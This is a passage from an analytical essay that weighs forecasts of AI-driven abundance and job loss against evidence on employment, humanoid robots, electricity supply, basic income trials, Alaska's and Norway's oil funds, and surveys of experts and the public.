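The labour share has been falling too. In the Bureau's measure for businesses outside farming, workers received 53.8% of output in the third quarter of 2025, the lowest since the series began in 1947. It was above 60% throughout the second half of the 20th century. Khosla expects the share to fall, but most of the decline so far came between 2000 and the early 2010s, well before ChatGPT. Economists have blamed trade with China, weaker unions, dominant companies and older kinds of automation. AI may have added to the latest drop, but nobody has separated its effect from the others.

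Productivity, the remaining item on Slok's list, is the most ambiguous. In the Bureau's first estimate for that quarter, output per hour grew at an annual rate of 4.9%, more than twice the usual pace. But quarterly figures vary a lot, and building data centres can raise output even if AI hasn't helped anyone work faster. It would take several years of such growth to make a convincing case, and Slok's remark remains fair for both productivity and total employment.

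### Young workers and call centres

National totals can hide effects on smaller groups. In *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (2025), Erik Brynjolfsson, Bharat Chandar and Ruyu Chen of Stanford University looked for the effects of AI among people starting their careers, where they would probably appear first. They followed employment by age and occupation using records from ADP, the largest American payroll company. Since the spread of generative AI, employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in the most exposed occupations, such as software development and customer service, had fallen by 13% relative to less exposed work. Older people in the same occupations kept their jobs. The decline was concentrated in occupations where people use AI to do the work for them, and was absent where they mostly use it as an aid.

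The decline could also have a cause other than AI. Interest rates rose sharply in 2022, and technology companies, which had hired too many people during the pandemic, stopped recruiting, so a young programmer would have struggled to find work in 2023 even without AI. To account for this, the Stanford economists compared exposed and unexposed workers within the same company, which removes anything that affects the whole company equally. The decline remained when they left out technology firms. These checks answer most of the objection, but not all of it, because a company short of money might stop hiring junior programmers before junior accountants.

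Researchers who studied whole workforces found much smaller effects. The Budget Lab at Yale and the Brookings Institution reported in October 2025 that the mix of American occupations had not changed much faster since the release of ChatGPT than it did when computers and the internet arrived. In *Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects* (2025), Anders Humlum and Emilie Vestergaard linked a survey of 25,000 Danish workers in occupations exposed to AI to official records of their pay and hours, and ruled out an average effect of more than 1% on either.

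These results can all be correct. If young people in the most exposed jobs make up 2% of American workers, a 13% fall in their number is about 425,000 jobs, or a quarter of one percent of total employment, which would hardly show in a study of the whole workforce. The fall is serious for the young people concerned, and it fits Khosla's sequence, in which companies first give experienced staff AI "interns" and need fewer human ones. Unemployment among people with a bachelor's degree was 2.4% in November 2026, down from 2.9% a year earlier, but these figures cover only people aged 25 and over and so exclude most of the group in the Stanford study.

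Call centres should be among the easiest workplaces to automate, since the work consists of talking and typing, often from a script. *After a Decade of Growth, Global Call Center Employment Is Shrinking*, published in October 2026 by the workforce data firm Revelio Labs, puts the number of call-centre workers worldwide 5.3% below its December 2023 peak. Of Revelio's 70 quarterly readings since 2009, only the latest eight show employment lower than a year earlier, and the most recent drop was the steepest.

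Only 10.8% of call-centre workers in middle-income countries who change jobs move into technical support, software or similar work, where median pay is 7% to 13% higher. Half go to other customer service, sales or office jobs, usually for less pay.

However, *AI was supposed to kill this industry* (The Straits Times, 2026) reports that the outsourcing industry was still growing in the Philippines, one of the world's main suppliers of outsourced office work, with about 1.9 million workers and revenue of $40 billion in 2025. Slok himself said that AI "is fueling its expansion", as quoted in Rogelberg's *The AI boom hasn’t stopped U.S. companies from hiring cheap offshore labor* (2026). The Philippine total includes programmers, accountants and many others who don't answer customers' calls, so it can grow while call centres shrink. Companies in rich countries may also be moving work abroad while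 automating it, which would fit Revelio's finding that the decline began in high-income countries.

Revelio also found that call centres in middle-income countries have stalled or shrunk since ChatGPT appeared, while other office work there kept growing, so AI is a likely cause. A loss of about 2% a year is still modest for work that machines can do so cheaply. The head of TaskUs, an outsourcing company, has said that AI agents could cut the cost of customer support by 25% to 50%, which would mean that most of the effect is still to come.

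### Humanoid robots

Musk's argument depends on humanoid robots as well as software, and there are very few of these robots. The research firm Omdia estimated that manufacturers shipped about 13,000 worldwide in 2025. Two Chinese companies, AgiBot and Unitree, made most of them, and many went to laboratories, schools and stage shows. Tesla shipped about 150. In January 2026 Musk told investors that Tesla's Optimus robot was still at the research stage and was not doing much work in the company's factories.

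Some humanoid robots have done factory work. Figure AI, a Californian competitor of Tesla, reported that its robots loaded more than 90,000 metal parts at a BMW plant in South Carolina during 2025. They operated for about 1,250 hours, compared with the roughly 1,800 hours an average American employee works in a year.

In November 2026 Google DeepMind announced a more recent trial, a proof of concept on Mercedes-Benz production lines. A humanoid running DeepMind's models picked and packed car parts with 96% success. Whether that is good enough depends on how much each failure disrupts production. At one part a minute, a robot would fail about 19 times in an eight-hour shift. The factory is better off with people if each failure stops the line, but if a worker can fix each one in a minute, one person could look after roughly 25 robots, which would save a lot of labour.

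The DeepMind robot ran on models made for robots. Artificial Analysis, a firm that benchmarks AI, tested whether general language models could also control a robot by giving them ten tasks to do with a simulated humanoid. The best model, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, succeeded in 61 of 100 attempts. With so few attempts, its true success rate could be anywhere from about 51% to 70%. The simulation also leaves out worn joints, wet floors and people who get in the way. Still, a model sold mainly for office work and programming controlling a simulated body at all is remarkable, and suggests that a shortage of software may not hold robots back for long.

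Khosla's forecasts of how many robots to expect differ by a factor of a thousand. He has predicted a million two-legged robots in ten years, but in March 2026 Rogelberg reported that Khosla expected a billion in the next decade.

A robot that works 20 hours a day works 140 hours a week, about as many as four American employees at the average of 34.4 hours each. If robots were as fast and skilled as people, a million of them would do the work of four million people, about 2.5% of the number employed in the United States. Factories already had around 4.7 million industrial robots in 2024, according to the International Federation of Robotics, and people still use money. Musk's prediction would require close to a billion humanoids, which would do the work of four billion people, more than the whole world now employs.

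Manufacturers shipped 13,000 robots in 2025. To build a million over the next ten years, they would have to increase shipments by about 36% a year, and many young industries have grown faster than that. To build a billion, they would have to almost triple shipments every year. In the last year they would make about 660 million robots, roughly seven times the world's annual production of motor vehicles. Musk might reply that robots will build robots, which would remove the shortage of factory workers, but the factories would still need land, motors, metals and power.

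### Electricity and chips

The International Energy Agency (IEA), an organisation of mostly rich countries that collects energy statistics, estimates that data centres used about 485 terawatt-hours (485 billion kilowatt-hours) of electricity in 2025. In November 2026 the IEA projected that they would use 1,000 terawatt-hours by 2030 under the policies governments have announced, which is growth of about 15.6% a year. AI facilities account for about three quarters of the projected increase.

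The IEA expects supply shortages to hold this growth back. New data centres wait years for a grid connection, and memory chips, power equipment and chip-packaging capacity are scarce. In Texas, Northern Virginia, Denmark and Finland, companies plan far more data centres than the local grid can support, and the agency says some will never be built. Epoch AI finds that demand for AI chips still exceeds supply. These shortages give some support to Citadel Securities' argument that scarce computing power would slow the replacement of workers.

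Electricity limits AI computation less than one might infer from the IEA's figures, because chips and software are doing more with each unit of power. Epoch AI estimates that the world's capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, far faster than any electricity grid has grown.

Physical production has no such easy gains. An economy with 11 times today's output would need 5.5 times as much electricity, even if it used half as much per dollar of output. Supply would have to grow by almost 19% a year to reach that in ten years. Data centres' electricity use is growing more slowly than that and is less than 2% of the world total, yet they are already running into shortages. A million robots would add little to demand, using less than 4 terawatt-hours a year if each draws 500 watts for 20 hours a day. A billion would use about 3,650 terawatt-hours, more than three times what the IEA projects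 for all data centres in 2030.

Musk's plan for solar-powered computing in orbit would avoid the queue for grid connections, but it would not power robots on the ground.

### Ten more years of the same trends

The simplest forecast for 2036 extends each trend at its present rate.

| Measure | Recent trend | After ten more years |
|---|---|---|
| American consumer prices | Up 22% in five years | 49% higher |
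| Cost of a given AI benchmark score | 13-fold cheaper each year | About 140 billion times cheaper |
| Call-centre employment | Down about 2% a year | Almost a fifth lower |
| Electricity use of data centres | Projected to grow 15.6% a year | 4.3 times as high |

The second row shows that such a forecast is of little use. If a question already costs a fraction of a cent, making it 140 billion times cheaper will make no practical difference, and Roodman and Bye's own figures show prices falling more slowly as each level of performance gets older. The important question for 2036 is which kinds of work AI will be able to do by then, and we can't answer it from the trend in the cost of work AI can already do.

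The employment figures have a different weakness. Machines often have little effect on jobs until they become cheaper or better than the alternative, and then the effect can be large. American farms had more horses and mules around 1915 than ever before, although steam engines had been in use for over a century and tractors were already on sale. By 1960 the number of animals had fallen by almost nine tenths, a decline that nobody could have foreseen from the 1915 count alone. Similarly, low unemployment in 2026 is weak evidence about whether AI will be able to replace most office workers in 2032.

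But the change from horses to tractors took more than 40 years, partly because factories had to build the tractors and farmers had to pay for them. Robots, power stations and houses also take time to build, so the number that exist now limits what 2036 can look like much more than the current unemployment rate does. Although a new AI model can reach a hundred million users within weeks, a country with a few hundred working humanoids today can't have a hundred million next year.

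Readers can also use 2028 shipments to check the forecasts before 2036. Manufacturers would ship about 33,000 humanoids that year on the path to a million robots, and about 335,000 on the path to a billion.

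## Experiments and funds that pay people without work

Musk's cheques and Khosla's basic income would go to people whether or not they had a job. No country pays everyone anything close to a salary, but charities and researchers have tried smaller payments, and Alaska has sent its residents a yearly dividend since 1982.

### A thousand dollars a month

Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, has often said that some form of basic income may be necessary as AI replaces workers, and he backed a large American trial of the idea. Through the non-profit OpenResearch, OpenAI provided $24 million of the nearly $40 million that participants received, according to the University of Toronto's *Eva Vivalt leads landmark basic income study*. Research grants paid for the analysis.

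The 3,000 participants were between 21 and 40 and lived in and around Dallas and Chicago, some of them in rural counties. Their household income averaged $29,900 in 2019. About 58% had a job and 57% lived with children. *The Employment Effects of a Guaranteed Income* (Vivalt, Rhodes and colleagues, 2024) explains that most had answered a letter offering "$50 or more" a month, so the trial didn't mainly attract people who hoped to live on the money. From November 2020 to October 2023, 1,000 participants chosen at random received $1,000 a month, and the other 2,000 received $50 a month as a comparison group. Nobody had to work, look for work or answer the surveys to get paid.

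| | $50 group | Effect of the larger payment |
|---|---|---|
| Hours worked per week | 30.3 | 1.3 fewer |
| Share with a job | 63% | 4.1 points lower |
| Average spell without a job | 7.8 months | 0.8 months longer |
| Household spending per month | $4,169 | $284 higher |

Partners cut their hours by about as much as participants did. Vivalt and colleagues estimate that a household earned about $3,200 less a year as a result, or 28 cents less for each extra dollar it received. The larger payment was $11,400 a year more than the small one, so the household still had about $8,200 a year more overall.

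Recipients used the free time mostly for leisure. The trial found no improvement in the quality of their jobs, although supporters of basic income often hope that it will let people hold out for better ones. The results rule out an average pay rise of more than 58 cents an hour. Recipients became more interested in starting a business, but hardly any more of them started one. Some younger recipients may have studied more, though that result could easily be due to chance.

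The fall in working hours reduced tax revenue by only about 4 cents per dollar paid out, and it would matter even less in Musk's 2036. Whether the money improved people's lives matters more for his prediction, and those results are less encouraging.

Recipients were more satisfied with their lives in the first year, but most of the difference had gone by the second. Miller, Rhodes and colleagues (2024), in *Does Income Affect Health?*, found the same pattern for stress and for having enough to eat. A one-year trial would have recorded these gains but missed their decline. Recipients went to hospitals and dentists more often, yet neither their own reports nor clinical measurements showed better physical health, and their mental health was no better after the first year.

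The gains may have faded because people got used to having more money. They may also have faded because the first year fell during the pandemic, when $1,000 may have relieved more worry than usual, and because recipients knew by the third year that the payments would soon stop. Studies of lottery winners, who get much larger sums and can keep them, have found lasting gains in well-being. The trial is therefore weak evidence that a permanent income would stop making people happier after a year.

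Recipients spent most of the money on everyday expenses. Their spending rose most on housing, food and cars, according to Bartik, Rhodes and colleagues (2024) in *The Impact of Unconditional Cash Transfers on Consumption and Household Balance Sheets*. They had somewhat more savings but also more debt, so after three years their net worth was about the same as the comparison group's. Few had built up a reserve for when the payments ended.

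### Other American trials

Landry (2024) reviewed shorter American pilots, which paid people for nine months to three years, and found little evidence that recipients started valuable businesses or went back to school. The Economic Security Project, which campaigns for such payments, argues in *Guaranteed Income* that cash helps most in periods of disruption, when income is unstable. If that is right, trials that mostly pay people with steady lives could understate how much cash would help someone who had just lost a job to AI.

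The effect on work can also depend on when researchers measure it. *Basic Income and the Dynamics of Employment and Human Capital* (García, Warren and Watson, 2025) examines a payment worth 21% of recipients' average income in a poor area outside the cities. After six months, employment among recipients was 58% lower than in the comparison group. Nine months later, the difference had disappeared. García and colleagues think people took time off, dealt with health problems and then went back to work. In the OpenResearch trial, the effect grew over time and shrank only towards the end, when recipients began looking harder for jobs.

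The American government ran four large experiments between 1968 and 1980 with a negative income tax, which pays people who earn little and reduces the payment as they earn more. Early analyses suggested that the payments broke up marriages. Partly for that reason, Senator Daniel Patrick Moynihan, who had helped design President Nixon's plan for a guaranteed income, turned against the idea in 1978. But the experiments had serious flaws, including participants who dropped out or misreported their income. *Newly unearthed records rewrite the history of North America's basic income experiments* (Dolan, 2026) reports that a new analysis of recently digitized archive records overturns the accepted view of how guaranteed cash affected working hours, divorce and happiness at home. The OpenResearch trial also found no effect on divorce, so Moynihan may have given up on a guaranteed income because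 of a mistaken finding.

### Twelve years of payments in Kenya

The longest trial is in Kenya, where the charity GiveDirectly promised every adult in 44 villages about $0.75 a day for 12 years. The payments began in 2018 and should continue until 2030. Adults in another 80 villages received the same daily amount for two years, and those in 71 villages each got about $500 at once. Another 100 villages received nothing. Banerjee, Faye and colleagues (2023) compared the four groups in *Universal Basic Income* after almost two years, when adults in all three paid groups had received about the same total. Two of these economists are unpaid directors of GiveDirectly.

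In the villages with the 12-year promise, the number of non-farm businesses rose by 25% and their net revenue nearly doubled. Most of the growth came from shops. People worked as many hours as before, but they spent fewer of them on other people's farms and more on their own businesses. Workers from outside the villages seem to have taken over the farm jobs, and wages rose. Consumption rose by 5%, nearly all of the increase was in food, and fewer people reported symptoms of depression.

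The two-year payments did less for business than the 12-year promise, although both groups had received the same amount by then. The difference could be chance. If it is real, an obvious explanation is that people have more reason to save for a shop when the income will continue for another decade. However, the single payment of $500 worked about as well as the 12-year promise.

Shop prices didn't change measurably, though the estimates are too rough to rule out a meaningful increase. But households reported that their land had gained more in value than all the money they had received. They had improved some of the land, and they may also have thought more people now wanted to live in their village. That fits the worry that landowners would collect much of the benefit of Musk's abundance, although these are owners' estimates, not sale prices.

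A working paper from late 2025 reported that GiveDirectly's cash programme in rural Kenya had a larger effect, reducing infant mortality by 48% and deaths before the age of five by 45% (TIME, 2026). The charity's head explained that a good hospital is no use to a pregnant woman who can't afford the journey there. Cash probably does more for health in rural Kenya than in Dallas because it pays for more basic things, so the American results may be a better guide to what Musk's cheques would do in a rich country.

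Studies in other poorer countries have had similar results to the Kenyan trial. Knight (2026), in *U.S. National Bureau of Economic Research (NBER) publishes meta-analisis*, summarises a review of 72 programmes that gave people cash without conditions. The review found clear gains on ten of thirteen outcomes, including income, school enrolment and the amount of work people did. There is less evidence on long-term effects. GiveDirectly's *What we know so far about the long-term impacts of cash* (2026) describes a Ugandan programme whose recipients earned more for up to four years. After nine years, people who had not received cash had largely caught up, but the men who had received it coped better during the pandemic.

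### Alaska's dividend

Alaska pays its dividend from oil wealth. In 1976 voters changed the state constitution so that at least a quarter of the royalties that companies pay for oil and minerals would go into a Permanent Fund, which invests the money. The fund has grown to $91.9 billion, according to Alaska News' *Permanent Fund sends $3.8 billion to the state* (2026). Under the constitution, the legislature can spend the fund's earnings but not its principal. Part of the earnings goes to residents, including children, who have lived in the state for at least a calendar year.

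The dividend is usually between $1,000 and $2,000, which is too little to live on. The Office of the Alaska Governor (2026) announced in *Alaska to Pay Nearly 600,000 Residents $1,000 PFD Plus $200 Energy Relief* that nearly 600,000 Alaskans qualified for a 2026 payment of $1,000 plus $200 towards energy bills. In *How to make the most of this year’s $1,200 Permanent Fund check*, White (2026) interviewed a financial adviser who suggested dividing the money equally between spending, saving and splurging, which is sensible advice for a bonus.

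The economists Damon Jones and Ioana Marinescu compared Alaska with a weighted mix of other states whose employment had followed a similar path before the dividend began. The share of Alaskans with a job didn't change, while the share working part-time rose by 1.8 percentage points. In their explanation, some people work less, but residents spend the dividend in local shops and restaurants, which then need more staff. A trial that pays a few people in a large city can't detect this extra hiring.

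State law sets the dividend by a formula based on the fund's average earnings over five years. Governments followed the formula until 2016, when low oil prices had left a large budget deficit and Governor Bill Walker vetoed about half of the payment. The state's supreme court ruled the next year that the formula doesn't bind the legislature. The legislature has paid less than the formula amount every year since, and it argues about the payment every spring.

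Keithley (2026), who campaigns for the full dividend, writes in *The Friday column* that the formula would have given each resident roughly $3,900 in 2026. He puts the total difference between that and the dividend actually paid at about $1.8 billion, and calls it the largest single source of revenue in the state budget. Matthew Berman, an economist at the University of Alaska Anchorage, has called such cuts "the most regressive tax ever proposed". A family of four lost about $10,800 in 2026 whether it earned $30,000 or $300,000.

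Alaska has no state income tax or general sales tax, and the fund now supplies about two-thirds of the revenue that legislators can spend freely. Alaska News' *Alaska's Permanent Fund had a banner year* (2026) reports that they drew $4.0 billion from it for the 2027 budget and dividend. Full dividends for 600,000 people would cost about $2.3 billion, more than half of that. To pay them, the state would need to cut schools and other services or introduce a tax, and many people who want the full dividend don't want the tax.

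### Norway's oil fund

Norway's fund, which Khosla cites as a model, pays money to the government rather than to individuals. It holds shares, bonds and property abroad and is now worth about $2 trillion. A rule that parliament adopted in 2001 limits what the government can spend from the fund, averaged over good and bad years, to the expected return after inflation. The government first assumed a return of 4% a year and lowered this to 3% in 2017. The money fills the gap between the state's spending and its revenue from sources other than oil, and pays for roughly a quarter of the budget. Norwegians benefit through hospitals, schools, pensions and lower taxes.

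The rule is a political agreement that a majority in parliament could drop, yet governments of both left and right have largely kept to it. The fund's growth has made that easier, because 3% of a larger fund is more money. Norwegian politicians have therefore rarely had to choose between the rule and a popular programme, a choice Alaska's politicians faced in 2016.

Even Norway's fund is too small to pay for a universal high income at today's returns. It holds about $360,000 per Norwegian, and a 3% return on that is a little under $11,000 a year. Paying everyone $60,000 a year at that rate would take $2 million per person. If AI raised the return to 10%, $600,000 per person would be enough. A country that started a fund now would have to build it up before wages fell, or acquire a large share of the AI companies in some other way.

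### From a bonus to a living

None of these cases tests a universal high income. The OpenResearch payment was about a quarter of what households in the comparison group lived on, and Alaska's 2026 dividend was about 2% of a $60,000 salary. The Kenyan payment covers basic food and little else. Nearly all the recipients lived among people who kept working and produced what the recipients bought.

If everyone could afford to stop working, far more people might do so than the trials suggest. People enjoy free time more when their friends are free too, and they face less disapproval for staying at home if their neighbours do the same. A large national payment could also push up rents, whereas the American trial had only 1,000 recipients spread over 19 counties in Texas and Illinois, too few to have that effect. In both the American and the Kenyan trials the money came from outside, so taxpayers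 gave up nothing to fund it. Taxing Kenyan villagers to fund their own basic income would have removed much of the extra spending that their shops depended on.

The trials also provide little evidence about whether recipients would defend a payment. Vivalt and colleagues report that $1,000 a month had no effect on recipients' political preferences or on how much they took part in politics. That is some evidence against the idea that people who receive cash payments come to support them politically, but these recipients had no reason to lobby anyone, because a charity gave them the money for a fixed period.

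In 1999, 83% of Alaskan voters opposed spending part of the fund's earnings on the state budget. The vote was advisory, but for years it kept politicians from cutting the dividend. In 2018 Mike Dunleavy won the governorship after promising full dividends and repayment of the earlier cuts, but the legislature still paid less. Voters have preserved the dividend, but not its size. The first one, in 1982, was also $1,000, which bought more than three times as much then as it does now.

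If Khosla's condition is about distribution, one favourable vote wouldn't satisfy it. Legislators would have to approve the sharing again in every budget, including when the fund's investments had done badly. Constitutional protection could help. Alaska's constitution protects the fund's principal, which is intact, but not the dividend, which legislators have cut.

A payment that people lived on might be as hard to cut as a pension, whereas most Alaskans can manage without a full dividend. But a larger payment would take up much more of the budget, so a government short of money would save more by cutting it. The dividend was $992 in 2020 and, with an energy payment, $3,284 in 2022. A family with two salaries can manage such swings, but a family with no other income would have had to live in 2020 on less than a third of what it received two years later.

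## Forecasts and opinion surveys

The Forecasting Research Institute runs a regular panel of AI scientists, company leaders, policy researchers, economists and "superforecasters", people who did exceptionally well in past forecasting tournaments. In April and May 2026 it asked them when artificial general intelligence would exist. The median expert said 2050 and the median superforecaster 2047, both assuming it happens this century, according to the institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*. Both dates are more than a decade after Musk's, and artificial general intelligence is a smaller milestone than the one he predicted.

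### What the panel meant by AGI

To count as AGI, a commercial system must outperform a professional at the 90th percentile on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation. AI could disrupt many offices long before meeting this high standard. But the system may cost up to five times as much as the person, and it doesn't have to do physical work. The panel's AGI could therefore exist in a world where people still do all the cooking, nursing and bricklaying. Musk's prediction also requires cheap machines for that work, and enough of them to make goods abundant by 2036.

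The cost allowance probably matters little, and much less than the missing robots. If AI gets 13 times cheaper each year, as Roodman and Bye found on benchmarks, a fivefold gap closes in about eight months.

The year 2050 also overstates the experts' confidence, because it assumes that most of the panel will agree before 2100 that AGI exists. The median expert gave that an 80% chance. Under that assumption, the chance of agreement is 25% by 2039, 50% by 2050 and 75% by 2065. Without it, the chance falls to roughly 20% by 2039 and 40% by 2050, and reaches 50% only in the late 2050s. The chance by 2036 is somewhat under 20%.

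The panel may be underestimating how fast AI is improving. METR, a group that evaluates AI models, measures the length of the software tasks that models can complete, in hours of human work. The median expert expected models to succeed at eight-hour tasks 80% of the time by 2030, and the median superforecaster by 2028. For the end of 2026 they expected about three and a half hours. On 8 May, before the survey closed, METR put a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model at 3 hours and 6 minutes, up from a record of 1.5 hours when the survey opened. In METR's original study, this length doubled about every seven months. At that pace it would pass eight hours in early 2027, three years before the experts' date.

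Correcting for this mistake moves the AGI date from 2050 to 2047 if the experts' forecasts are all three years too late, or to around 2031 if they make every wait almost five times too long. The second correction is surely too strong, because AI has improved fastest in software, but it shows why nobody should treat 2050 as a firm date.

On a scale devised by the statistician Nate Silver, the experts gave a 35% chance that by 2040 AI will matter at least as much as agriculture did.

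### What economists expect

For *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, Karger, Kuusela and colleagues (2026) surveyed 69 economists, 52 people who work at AI companies or on AI policy, 38 superforecasters and 401 members of the public between October 2025 and February 2026. Respondents considered three levels of AI progress by 2030. At the "rapid" level, AI surpasses people at most mental and physical work, robots can help in any home or factory, and the machines are as cheap and reliable as people are today. This is close to what Musk expects from the technology. On average, the economists gave the rapid level a 14% chance.

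The table gives median forecasts for 2050. Growth is the yearly average over the preceding five years, and income is adjusted for inflation.

| | Recent level | Economists, overall | Economists, rapid AI | AI experts, rapid AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GDP growth | 2.4% | 2.5% | 3.5% | 5.3% |
| Adults working or seeking work | 62.6% | 58.3% | 55% | 54% |
| Labour share | 55.5% | 50% | 45% | 40% |
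| Wealth held by the richest 10% | 71.2% | 75% | 80% | 80% |
| Median household income | $80,610 | $93,175 | $100,000 | $95,000 |

Ten years of 3.5% growth would make output 1.4 times as large, compared with the 11 times Musk mentioned to Beddoes. At the AI experts' 5.3%, output would be only 1.7 times as large. In this scenario, most adults still have jobs or want them, and the typical household is about a quarter richer than in 2023. If AI advances rapidly, economists expect average life satisfaction to be 6.5 out of 10 in 2050, slightly below today's 6.7.

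The last row is the most relevant to Khosla's argument. Compared with the economists, the AI experts expect faster growth but a lower median household income. They evidently think much of the extra output will go to owners of capital.

I find the economists' growth figure hard to square with the scenario they were given.

In Korinek and Suh's model, output would grow by 18% a year if machines could do most work as cheaply as people. The economists' written reasons for expecting slower growth mostly concern delay. They point out that electricity, cars and personal computers took decades to raise productivity, and they expect shortages of energy and chips. Delay may well explain slow growth in 2030, but it is a less convincing explanation for 2050, twenty years after the machines arrive. The economists themselves aren't very sure that change will be slow. In the rapid case, their combined forecasts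 leave about a one in seven chance that fewer than 45% of adults will be working or looking for work by 2050.

The sample is also small. Karger and colleagues invited 4,866 experts, and 147 completed the survey, which took eight hours on average. Only two economists in the final group came from the list of famous names.

Karger and colleagues also found that the economists disagree more about what capable AI would do to the economy than about how capable it will become. So impressive new models wouldn't necessarily bring the sceptics closer to Musk's view, since they would want to see the effects in output and jobs.

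### Executives and Anthropic's staff

When Fortune reported Khosla's forecasts in March 2026, Rogelberg contrasted them with a survey in which 90% of executives saw no effect of AI on jobs or productivity. *Firm Data on AI* (Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues, 2026) reports the survey, which covered executives at nearly 6,000 firms in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia between November 2025 and January 2026. More than 90% said AI had not affected employment at their own firm over the previous three years, and 89% said the same of sales per employee, although 69% of the firms were using AI.

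The executives expected AI to raise productivity by 1.4% and output by 0.8% over the next three years, and to cut employment by 0.7%. The American executives expected a productivity gain of 2.25%. NBER's *Global Evidence on Business Use of AI* reports that roughly 60% expected no effect on employment in those years. At a rate of 1.4% every three years, AI would raise productivity by less than 5% over a decade.

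Executives know their own firms well, and few of the respondents were probably impostors, because central banks helped recruit them. But they used AI for only an hour and a half a week on average, and they answered before the models of 2026 came out. The survey also leaves out firms that don't exist yet, and the managers of a company with a thousand employees may not foresee losing their customers to a new one with ten employees and a lot of AI.

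Anthropic's employees, who use the newest models every day, expect far more from AI than the American public does. Sacher, Cotter and colleagues (2026) asked both groups mostly the same questions in August 2026 for *The AI expectations gap*. 91% of staff and 39% of the public expect AI to be capable of a Nobel-level discovery by 2030. More than half of the staff think AI will be able to do at least 80% of their present work by then, compared with 5% of American workers.

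A Korean summary of the report, *2030년까지 AI의 발전 기대에 대한 차이 연구* (2026), lists samples of 1,334 employees and 10,980 adults from an online panel. Anthropic's economists used a model of the economy to convert each person's answers into a growth rate for 2030. The median was 17.1% for employees and 5.4% for the public, though respondents did not necessarily expect these rates themselves. When Karger and colleagues asked members of the public directly for a growth forecast, the median answer for 2030 was 2.4%. Either people don't see what their expectations about AI imply for growth, or the model overestimates how much time saved at work raises output.

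Even at 17.1% a year, output would take about 15 years to grow elevenfold. Anthropic has also published scenarios for the American economy, which it doesn't present as forecasts. *How AI might reshape the economy* (Brown, 2026) charts the most extreme one, in which GDP reaches $44.4 trillion in January 2030, compared with $33.6 trillion without AI. GDP would grow a little over 9% a year from 2026 in that scenario, about a third of the rate Musk's number requires.

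Anthropic's staff have a financial interest in AI's success, and many of them write software, which AI does unusually well. Their predictions may be right for their own jobs but not for other kinds of work, such as nursing.

### Musk's record

Musk has made so many dated predictions that anyone can assemble a flattering or a damning list. This one includes some of each.

| Year | Prediction | Outcome |
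|---|---|---|
| 2011 | SpaceX will launch people into space in about three years | It did so in May 2020 |
| 2014 | Tesla will make 500,000 cars a year by 2020 | It made about 510,000 in 2020 |
| 2016 | A Tesla will drive itself across the United States by the end of 2017 | An owner reported such a trip in December 2025, supervising from the driver's seat |
| 2019 | A million Tesla robotaxis will be on the road in 2020 | A small service opened in June 2025, with an employee in each car |
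| 2021 | Tesla will have a prototype humanoid robot in 2022 | It showed one in September 2022 |
| 2024 | At least 1,000 Optimus robots will be working at Tesla in 2025 | Tesla shipped about 150, and they did little factory work |

In 2016 Musk moved the target date in his car forecast from 2020 to 2018, but the original date proved right.

The person who told Khosla that Musk is usually 10 to 15 years early was exaggerating, at least for these cases. The astronauts flew six years late, and the drive across the country came eight years late. Adding those delays to 2036 gives 2042 to 2044. But Musk had forecast the astronaut flight three years ahead, so it took three times as long as he predicted, and a ten-year forecast off by the same factor would come true in 2056. The self-driving trip took about eight times as long as he predicted, a factor that would move the date into the next century.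 These cases support a date later than 2036, but there are too few to determine which.

He has also moved his AI forecasts later. In December 2024 he gave about a 100% chance that AI would exceed the combined intelligence of all humans by 2030. In July 2026 he told Beddoes it would take about five more years, or until about 2031.

Some of Musk's predictions failed because of Tesla rather than the technology. Waymo, Google's sister company, opened a driverless taxi service to the public in Phoenix in October 2020, the year for which Musk had promised robotaxis. Abundance in 2036 wouldn't depend on his companies alone, so his prediction could come true through a rival's work. But his successful predictions were about things that engineers could build and test. He has no comparable record of predicting how a whole society will change its institutions, including one as old as money.

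### Khosla's record

Khosla's best-known forecast is about doctors. In January 2012 he wrote in TechCrunch, a technology news site, that people would eventually not need the average doctor, and later that year he argued that technology would replace 80% of what doctors do. In 2018 American regulators approved the first AI system that makes a diagnosis without a doctor's interpretation, for an eye disease caused by diabetes. Yet the United States has more doctors now than in 2012. Khosla saw early that software could diagnose illness, but his forecast about the average doctor can't be proved wrong because it has no date.

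Between September 2024 and March 2026, Khosla moved his 80% forecast for jobs from within 25 years to around 2030. The two forecasts are compatible, since 2030 falls within the 25 years, but bringing the date forward by almost two decades in 18 months suggests that the first was little more than a guess. We can check the new date soon. The Anthropic employees who expect AI to do most of their own work by 2030 roughly agree with him, but very few American workers do.

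Khosla also told Fortune that today's five-year-olds are unlikely ever to look for a job. They will turn 25 in about 2046. The economists expect well over half of American adults to be working or looking for work in 2050, even if AI advances rapidly.

Khosla's investments are also part of his forecasting record. As Rogelberg notes, his firm was among OpenAI's first institutional investors in 2019, three years before ChatGPT. He also backed KiOR, a company that planned to make fuel from wood chips and went bankrupt in 2014. A venture capitalist can make a lot of money from a few enormous successes despite many failures, so he has good reason to take unlikely futures seriously. This helps him find companies, but his forecasts may describe what could happen more often than what probably will.

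Khosla's forecasts are also harder to test because they depend on politics. If AI doctors remain rare in 2036, he can blame the law, and he might be right. A fair test would look at places that allow AI doctors. Politics would not be the obstacle there if patients still preferred human doctors.

### What the public fears and supports

Anthropic (2026) surveyed nearly 52,000 Americans in November and December 2025 and found that 64% feared job losses from AI, the most common fear in every state. But 48% put curing diseases such as cancer among their top three hopes for AI, making it the most common hope. The public could therefore welcome AI in medical research but resist it at work. Khosla's favourite example, an AI that replaces family doctors, involves both the hope for medical progress and the fear of job losses.

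People who fear losing jobs to AI don't necessarily want to ban it. Gallup came closer to asking about adoption in spring 2025, when 80% of Americans said the government should keep rules on AI safety and data security even if AI then develops more slowly. A politician could satisfy that majority's wish for caution without stopping anyone from using AI.

Opposition may grow as people's expectations change. Sacher and colleagues found that people who expect AI to do more of their own work also expect higher unemployment, and that this link is about equally strong among Anthropic's staff and the public. On average, American workers think AI will be able to do 28% of their work by 2030, while the staff say 75%. If the public came to expect as much of AI as the staff do, it would probably worry more about jobs.

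On sharing the gains, Karger and colleagues described specific policies and asked whether the government should adopt them.

| Policy | Public in favour | Economists in favour |
|---|---|---|
| Retraining for displaced workers, up to $25,000 a year | 78.5% | 71.8% |
| A federal job at $15 an hour or more for any adult who wants one | 57.1% | 13.7% |
| A tax on heavy electricity use by AI, paid out as cheques | 55.2% | 30.5% |
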